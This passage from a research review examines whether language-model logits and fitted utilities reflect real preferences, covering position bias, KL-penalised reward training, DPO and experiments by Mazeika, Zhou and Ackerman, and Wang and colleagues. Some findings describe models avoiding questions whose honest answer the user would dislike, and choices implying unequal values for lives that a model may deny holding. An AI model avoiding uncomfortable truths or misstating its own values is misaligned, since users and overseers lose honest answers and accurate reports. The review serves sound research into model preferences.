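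Most studies repeat the whole process from the start, which measures only the combined variation from the reasoning and the final choice of answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tests reasoning models on the entrance exam for American law schools, samples five independent responses to each question and counts how often all five agree. Each response has its own reasoning and one answer, so we cannot tell from the count whether a disagreement began in the reasoning or in the final choice.

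The split also depends on where the reasoning stops and the answer starts. If the reasoning ends with "so I prefer B", the label that follows is nearly certain, and almost all the variance counts as reasoning even if the choice was still open until that sentence. A better approach is to resample from several points in the text. On average, the remaining variance can only shrink as more of the text is fixed, and the model makes its choice where the variance drops.

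Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues come closest to doing this. They tested 16 open-weight models on maths and science questions, stopped the reasoning every 16 tokens, and sampled 16 continuations from each stopping point to estimate the distribution of final answers. In one example, 12 is the most likely answer at first, but its probability later shifts to 18. Instruction-tuned models considered fewer answers and committed to one earlier than base models did, and raising the temperature had the opposite effect.

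Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also report how much their measures vary between models, between tasks, and between individual traces for the same model and task. Differences between traces account for the largest part of the variance on every measure. For the effective number of answers in contention, they account for about two thirds, according to the published figures. The analysis used one trace per question, so these differences include those between easy and hard questions, and the two-thirds figure does not give the split between reasoning and final token.

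Other studies suggest that much of the randomness enters during the reasoning. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) found that turning thinking on raised the variance of a reply's log-probability by a factor of up to 10, and that tokens in the reasoning were harder to predict than those in the answer. But two lines of reasoning can differ in every sentence and still recommend the same option, so variance in the text can overstate variance in the choice. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) gives better evidence about the choice. It restarts the reasoning from intermediate points and takes the most common result, which improved accuracy on a maths competition by up to 13%. The restarts must therefore often have ended in a different answer from the original.

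All of these studies use questions with correct answers, and none of them splits the variance in choices between options into its two parts. The sizes of those parts are still unknown for preferences.

### Reasoning and position bias in four small models

In a robustness check, Buchanan and Foster told four of the open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio. The table shows the average pull towards A and the logit scale, without and with reasoning. The last two columns give the pull divided by the scale, which is in percentage points of expected return.

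| Model | Pull, without | Pull, with | Logit scale, without | Logit scale, with | Pull in points of return, without | Same, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 | 0.039 | 0.182 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 | 0.098 | 0.237 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 | 0.249 | 0.260 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 | 0.311 | 0.608 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

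Reasoning did not remove the bias in any of the models. In three models the pull towards A grew, and in Qwen3 8B it turned into a pull towards B. The larger logit scale does not explain this growth, because the pull also grew when measured in points of return. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may rationalise the bias or add new forms of path dependence.

The logit scale rose in all four models, though hardly at all in Gemma 2. Buchanan and Foster take the higher scale as a sign of more deterministic choices. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) similarly found that prompting for reasoning gave token distributions with much lower entropy on tasks with a fixed set of answers.

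That conclusion may not hold for repeated answers. A logit gap at the end of a line of reasoning describes the choice given that line. If half the lines end with a gap of 8 in favour of A and half with a gap of 8 in favour of B, every final token is almost certain given its line, but the model still chooses A and B equally often. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports a related problem. In tests with known answers, confidence in the final answer tokens was a poor guide to whether the response was right.

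The pull is just as ambiguous. With two options of equal value, the model would answer A 93% of the time if every line ended with a gap of 2.6 towards A, but only 66% of the time if the lines ended with gaps of 8 in one direction or the other and averaged 2.6 towards A. In their account of the check, Buchanan and Foster do not say how many lines they sampled for each pair, so the choice rates behind the averages are uncertain. To correct for position in a model that reasons, a researcher should average the choice probabilities over many lines in each layout, then convert the two averages into log-odds and take half the difference.

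Published estimates of risk aversion also changed when the models reasoned first, falling by about 45% in Llama and 43% in Ministral and rising by 24% in Gemma 2 and 27% in Qwen3. Ministral was more risk-averse than Gemma 2 when it answered immediately, but less so when it reasoned first. Unlike the logit scale, risk aversion is a ratio that temperature and noise should not affect, so this change is harder to attribute to them. For these four models, the preference measured from one token does not reliably predict the preference shown after reasoning.

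### Current reasoning models

Those four are small models prompted to reason. Current reasoning models are trained to think at length and may behave differently. Li and colleagues found little position bias in such models, but that test varied the position of a document in a set the model had to search, not the position of an option in a menu. It is easier to be consistent when finding a fact than when choosing between two things of nearly equal value.

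*Tampered ML* (2026) tests something closer to a choice by having models compare a machine learning research design with a version containing a planted flaw and pick the better one. Models often picked the original in one order but the flawed version when the order was reversed, and their errors usually favored the same position. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible order effects. Yet when it chose correctly, a separate model checking its explanations judged that it had identified the planted flaw 92% of the time.

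A model can therefore explain its choice well in one order and still choose differently in the other. Order also affected the reasoning. When the original design came second, several models reasoned for longer and reported less confidence, even on some items they got right. In the mixture, swapping the options changes the probabilities of the lines of reasoning as well as the final logits. These comparisons have a right answer, so the errors could reflect limited ability more than a bias that would appear between equally good options.

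Researchers can measure choice rates in both orders for the newest proprietary models, but providers' restrictions often prevent them from fixing a line of reasoning and resampling the answer. Tool use adds another source of variation. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that may respond to the same message by checking an account, asking a question or escalating the case. Its next input depends on that step and on the current state of a live database. To repeat only the final choice, a researcher would have to record the tools' responses and replay them along with the reasoning.

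## Whether logits measure preferences, predictions or learned rewards

Suppose a model chooses a cautious portfolio over a risky one 70% of the time after a researcher has cancelled the effects of position, turned off truncation and set T to 1. The log-odds gap is 0.85, but researchers disagree about what such a gap measures.

Buchanan and Foster treat the logits as a utility index and the randomness as decoding noise, so a 70–30 split in favor of the cautious portfolio means the model weakly prefers it. Mazeika and colleagues come closer to treating such a split as a firm preference with errors. They use a random utility model to account for noise in the answers, and they score its accuracy only by which outcome wins each pair, so 70–30 counts the same as 99–1.

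Others doubt that the gap expresses the model's own preference. Emily Bender and colleagues popularised the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021 for the view that language models recombine text they have seen. On this view, the split is a forecast of what a writer would put next. Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a chatbot plays characters and keeps several possible ones open until the text rules some out. The split would then be a mixture of characters, with most of the weight on those who favour the cautious portfolio. Finally, the decoder may produce the split.

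| Reading of a 70–30 split | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak preference | The gap grows in step with the difference in value, whatever the wording | Equal differences in value give very different gaps |
| Firm preference with errors | The majority answer survives rewording and guides other behaviour | The majority answer changes with the wording or guides nothing else |
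| Forecast of a writer | The split changes with the writer whom the prompt describes | The split stays the same for very different writers |
| Mixture of characters | Answers within one conversation fit together, and naming a character removes most of the split | Answers within one conversation vary independently |
| Product of the decoder | Temperature and truncation change the split | The split stays the same when those settings change |

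The last reading is correct for one-token answers, since decoder settings can turn a 70–30 split into almost any other split with the same majority. But these settings do not explain why one logit is higher than the other, so this reading is compatible with all the other readings.

### What pretraining rewards

The case for the forecasting reading starts from pretraining, which *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) describes as maximising the log-likelihood of each token given the tokens before it. Suppose one context appears many times in the training text, followed by "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. If the network gives "tea" the probability p, its average score is

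0.7 × ln p + 0.3 × ln(1 − p)

The score is −0.69 at p = 0.5, −0.61 at p = 0.7 and −1.39 at p = 0.99. It peaks at exactly 0.7, so the network does best by matching the frequencies in the text, and much worse by giving the more common answer almost all the probability. A network that reached the optimum would have a logit gap of 0.85 between "tea" and "coffee" without preferring either drink.

The 70% could come from writers who each waver between the drinks, or from a population in which 70% always choose tea. McFadden's second interpretation of random utility, a population with stable but different tastes, therefore has a counterpart in a single model answering a fixed prompt, where the population is the writers of the training text.

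The objective describes an optimum that a real network only approximates. Few training texts compare a 5% return at 10% risk with a 12% return at 20% risk, so the network has to extrapolate from other text about investors. Post-training then changes the logits, and the writer whose text the network predicts becomes the assistant in a chat.

Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B simulate more than 30 politicians and party averages, and fitted utilities over 150 policy proposals to each. The simulated politicians spread out from left to right, while language models answering without an assigned persona clustered closely together. This is some evidence that the same weights can produce choices that fit very different values when the prompt names a different speaker, as both the forecasting and the character readings predict. The clustering suggests that the default assistant is a fairly narrow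 character, at least on politics.

A researcher could test for a mixture of characters by asking two related questions in one conversation. If 70% of the characters are always cautious and 30% are always bold, the two answers should match every time. If each answer is instead an independent, error-prone report of a firm preference, with a 70% chance of being cautious, the two answers will differ 42% of the time. Matching answers would not distinguish a mixture of characters from forecasts of what a writer would say, though, because most writers are consistent, so a good forecaster would also expect the second answer to fit the first.

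Models also lean toward some answers when there is little to value in the choice. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied questions with many acceptable answers, such as what to name a child. It examined 29 features of short answers, including length, alphabetical order, popularity and sound, and found strong, reproducible leanings for or against some of them. A reproducible gap in the logits is therefore weak evidence that a model values what it chooses.

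### Rewards with a penalty

Reinforcement learning gives the utility reading its best theoretical support, because it trains the model towards higher-scoring answers instead of more frequent ones. Developers usually add a penalty for departing from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage. For a single prompt, the training objective is to maximise

Σ p(i) × r(i) − λ × Σ p(i) × ln[p(i)/q(i)]

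Here p(i) is the model's probability for answer i, q(i) is the reference model's probability, r(i) is the reward and λ is the penalty weight. The second sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they diverge.

To find the best probabilities, set the derivative with respect to each p(i) to zero while keeping their sum at one. This gives ln p(i) = ln q(i) + r(i)/λ + a constant, an optimum that Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, also use. Subtracting the equation for B from the one for A removes the constant:

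ln[p(A)/p(B)] = ln[q(A)/q(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)]/λ

The trained model is again a Luce rule, in which each answer's weight is its probability under the reference model times exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the penalty weight. The log-odds between two answers therefore equal their log-odds under the reference model plus the difference in their rewards divided by λ.

Suppose the reference model has a gap of 1.5 towards A, so it chooses A 82% of the time. B's reward is 0.1 higher than A's, and λ is 0.1. The new gap is 1.5 − 0.1/0.1 = 0.5, so the trained model still chooses A 62% of the time, although B earns more. Always choosing B would earn 0.1 more than always choosing A, but it would incur a penalty of 0.17.

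| Penalty weight λ | Gap towards A | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 0.02 | −3.5 | 3% |

Unlike sampling temperature, the penalty weight can change which one-token answer a model gives most often. Two developers who used the same reward but different penalty weights could therefore produce models that usually give opposite answers.

Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimization (DPO) on this formula in 2023. Solving it for the reward gives

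r(A) − r(B) = λ × (the model's log-odds gap − the reference model's gap)

DPO starts from pairs of replies in which people have marked the better one. It assumes that these people follow Luce's rule with r as their utility, then trains the language model until the rewards implied by its log probabilities, relative to those of a reference model, fit the marks. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes this log ratio as the standard form of an implicit reward. Because the utilities in DPO belong to the people who marked the replies, a model that has learned them perfectly has learned what those people prefer, and may or may not share their preferences.

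### What the reward reading assumes

The formula holds only if training has reached the optimum. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) explicitly makes a version of this assumption by treating the instruction-tuned model as the result of optimising a reward on the pretrained one. It counts fine-tuning on example conversations as a special case in which the dataset fixes the reward. But real training runs stop early and combine several stages. They also update weights that all prompts share, so rewarding one kind of answer can shift the logits in unrelated choices.

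The reward must also concern the choice in question. Graders score replies for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, and few will have scored "A" against "B" for two sensible portfolios. If both answers earn the same reward, the formula keeps the gap between them the same as in the reference model. For a question that training never covered, the reward reading is therefore the same as the forecasting reading.

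The final split alone does not show how much came from the reward. A gap of 0.85 could come entirely from the reference model, with no difference in reward. If λ is 0.1, it could also come from a reward gap of 0.085 towards A with no reference gap, or from a reference gap of 2.85 towards A combined with a reward gap of 0.2 towards B. A researcher needs the reference model and λ to separate the terms, and companies rarely publish them. If the reference is a base model, the letters it gives may also be poor answers. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) scores the text of each option instead of a letter for models without instruction training, because these models do not reliably follow the answer format.

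Some researchers read rewards from one model's logits without a reference model. *LC-ERD* (2026) argues that logits from next-token training equal a "soft Q-function", the reward for emitting a token plus the expected reward for what follows, and recovers a reward from that function. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) takes the average log-likelihood of a reply as the reward and says this reward reflects the model's "inherent preferences".

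These equivalences have the same weakness as fitting Luce's rule to a single menu. If the reference model gives every answer the same probability, any set of positive probabilities is optimal for the reward λ × ln p(i). A base model would then assign tea a higher reward than coffee because tea is more common in its training text. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) notes that every language model defines an implicit reward through its log probabilities, so having one does not show that a model has preferences.

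Christian and colleagues calculated the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B for the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Raw log ratios give extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would emit, so they multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models. "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" was second from the bottom. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. The calculated reward describes a real difference between the models, but neither of them learned it, because Llama was not made by training Gemma on a reward.

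Their study also makes the two terms of the formula harder to separate. Reward models, the separate networks that score replies during reinforcement learning, usually start out as language models. Among ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The same difference appeared in the log probabilities of the pretrained models. A learned reward can therefore contain leanings acquired from pretraining text, before any training on human judgements.

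### The same dispute about people

Economists have long disagreed about why people choose differently on different occasions. People may make errors, their tastes may change from moment to moment, or they may randomise on purpose. To separate these accounts, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) asked people the same question three times in a row, after telling them it would be repeated. Most people still changed their answer on some questions, and some paid to have a coin decide. Changing tastes do not easily explain reversals within a minute, and people who pay for a coin flip are not simply making an error.

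The formula alone does not settle how to interpret people's choices either. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived the same expression in 2015 for a person who incurs a cost to learn about the options. In their model, λ is the cost of information and q(i) is how often the person chooses option i on average. The person makes mistakes only because the information needed to avoid them is not worth its cost.

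In language models, the closest equivalent to changing tastes is variation between writers or between lines of reasoning. Training can also produce an equivalent of deliberate randomisation, because the penalty it uses can make a spread of answers optimal. But the developer chose that penalty, so the spread is not evidence that the model prefers to randomise.

### Installing a known risk attitude

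Buchanan and Foster also used their fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to check their estimates of risk aversion. They picked a target, β*, and trained the logit gap for each portfolio pair towards κ(Δμ − β*ΔR), the log-odds of an investor with that risk aversion. Extra penalties discouraged faults such as position bias. They then estimated β on held-out pairs.

| Target β* | Estimated β | Standard error | R² |
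|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | 0.999 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | 0.994 |

The untrained model's estimate was 0.0091. The new estimates are about four standard errors from their targets, contrary to the paper's statement that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. These errors are tiny in practice. For a choice between portfolios returning 5% and 12%, with standard deviations of 10% and 20%, the error in the second row changes the difference in value by less than 0.03 percentage points of return.

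The test validates the estimator because the right answer is known. It also shows that the network learned a rule that works for new portfolios. But training forced the logit gaps to follow the formula that the estimator later fitted, so the test does not show that logit gaps follow this formula in networks trained differently.

The trained model is also consistent with reading logits as predictions. If the training text had contained the answers of many investors who chose by a logit rule with a β of 0.0045, ordinary next-token training would have pushed the logits towards the same gaps. A harder test would be to train a model without setting its logit gaps, for example by rewarding it for its portfolios' returns under a known utility function, and then check whether the estimator recovers that function.

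Buchanan and Foster's robustness checks give more direct evidence about untrained models. Their main sample used pairs with widely spread differences in return and risk. When they drew pairs at random from the same grid, the estimated logit scale rose in all seven open-weight models, by 7% in Llama 3.1 8B and by up to 47% in Qwen3 8B. If logit gaps were proportional to differences in the fitted value, the scale would not depend on the choice of pairs. This increase suggests the gaps grow less than proportionally as the options move further apart.

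Wording mattered even more in some models. The table gives the estimated β for the same pairs under three versions of the prompt.

| Model | Original | Compact format | Neutral rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

Gemma's estimate hardly changed between the original wording and the compact format, so a stable utility function is a reasonable summary of its choices in this task. Llama was the second most risk-averse of the twelve models under the original wording but nearly risk-neutral in the compact format, so its β describes the model's behavior under a particular prompt.

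### Whether fitted utilities motivate a model

If a fitted utility measures a model's preferences, it should also predict what the model does when the outcome depends on its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with outcomes about countries, religions, animal species and policies, such as saving 1,000 people of a given nationality from terminal illness. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, and at least 89% for every combination of model and outcome type.

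Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented the task as a competition and named an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman ran each task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Three language models that did not see the outcomes judged which text was better, comparing each pair in both orders. Zhou and Ackerman excluded ties from the analysis.

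The study covered 8,400 such pairs. Zhou and Ackerman also ran three comparisons to check that the models could vary their quality and that the judges could detect the difference.

| First version against second | First version wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urging the model to perform well against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
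| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference to quality in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the effort instruction improved quality in 25 of them. Larger gaps in utility did not change this result, and neither did letting the models reason before writing the essays. The interval includes small effects, but its upper end in log-odds is only about an eighth of the effort instruction's effect.

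The result is evidence against treating the fitted utilities as motives. It fits the forecasting and character interpretations well, especially because the quality of the text depended on how the prompt described the writer, though instruction-following could also explain that effect.

The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. A person who cares about pandas might not write a better essay just because a form included a promise to save some. The results for harmful outcomes show that the models did not ignore the promises altogether, but Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained models against them. The study also left out the most capable models because of their cost. In earlier work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman cite, preferences predicted donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.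 Fitted utilities may therefore predict a model's other decisions without affecting its effort.

### The argument from coherence

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models have values because their choices are too consistent to be a collection of copied opinions. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. As models became more capable, the utility of a lottery also came closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. This held even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with the candidates in an election.

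They also found evidence of the utilities in the networks' internal activations. A linear formula applied to a model's activations predicted its choices, and in larger models it was nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

The strongest point for their view is that fitted utilities sometimes differ from what a model says about itself. GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the model may deny valuing nationalities differently when asked directly. A model that only repeated acceptable opinions would be unlikely to show this pattern. Yet Zhou and Ackerman found that outcomes of the same kind had no value as incentives.

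Coherence rules out random answers, but it does not show whose values the answers express. A model that accurately predicts what coherent writers would say would also give coherent answers, and would need some internal record of how much people value things. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities to simulated politicians, and Llama can imitate a senator without holding that senator's values. They found that larger models have more similar utilities, and suggest that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. That overlap would also make the models' answers converge if they were only predictions of what people would write.

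*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses the same question but keeps one statement fixed and replaces the other with a series of graded versions, with and without reasoning. This test is more demanding than counting cycles. If a model values what the varied statement describes, its choice rate should move steadily in one direction along the series.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) answer a different objection, that the models in such studies never face the consequences of their choices. They had 20 models choose between two tasks at T = 1 and then carry out their choice. They define a preference as a stable disposition to choose some things over others, which does not require a desire or a feeling. The paper cites Zhou and Ackerman's result, which on this definition does not show that models lack preferences.

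In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They picked the short version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues fitted Luce's rule for pairs, with a term for position, and reported the results as Elo scores, where 400 points equal 2.3 logits. Questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear scored 310 points, or about 1.8 logits, lower than otherwise equal questions, so a model choosing between the two would pick the unwelcome one 14% of the time.

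Different readings explain different parts of these results. Raters tend to mark down unwelcome answers, so the reward reading would explain why models avoid uncomfortable truths. Aversion to tedium is harder to explain this way because, as Wang and colleagues point out, training often rewards models for tedious work. They call such preferences emergent. But human writers complain about tedious work too, so a model that predicts human behaviour would show the same aversion.

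The models almost always preferred "leisure" questions, which the researchers had constructed from what models write when free to choose a topic. In the main set, these 20 questions were synthetic and the other 180 came from Quora users. The models also preferred well-written questions, so they may have favoured the leisure questions partly for their style.

*Social Priors* (2026) adapts the design in a way that could separate some of the readings. It presents the same task in versions that differ only in who benefits, such as a user who needs the result, the model itself, or nobody because no one will read it. A model rewarded for helpfulness should favour the tasks that somebody needs, while a model that liked a task for its own sake should choose it even when nobody will read the result. The models can also decline both tasks, and the analysis gives that answer a utility of zero. The option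 to decline shows whether a model would choose either task over doing nothing, which a choice between the two tasks alone cannot show.
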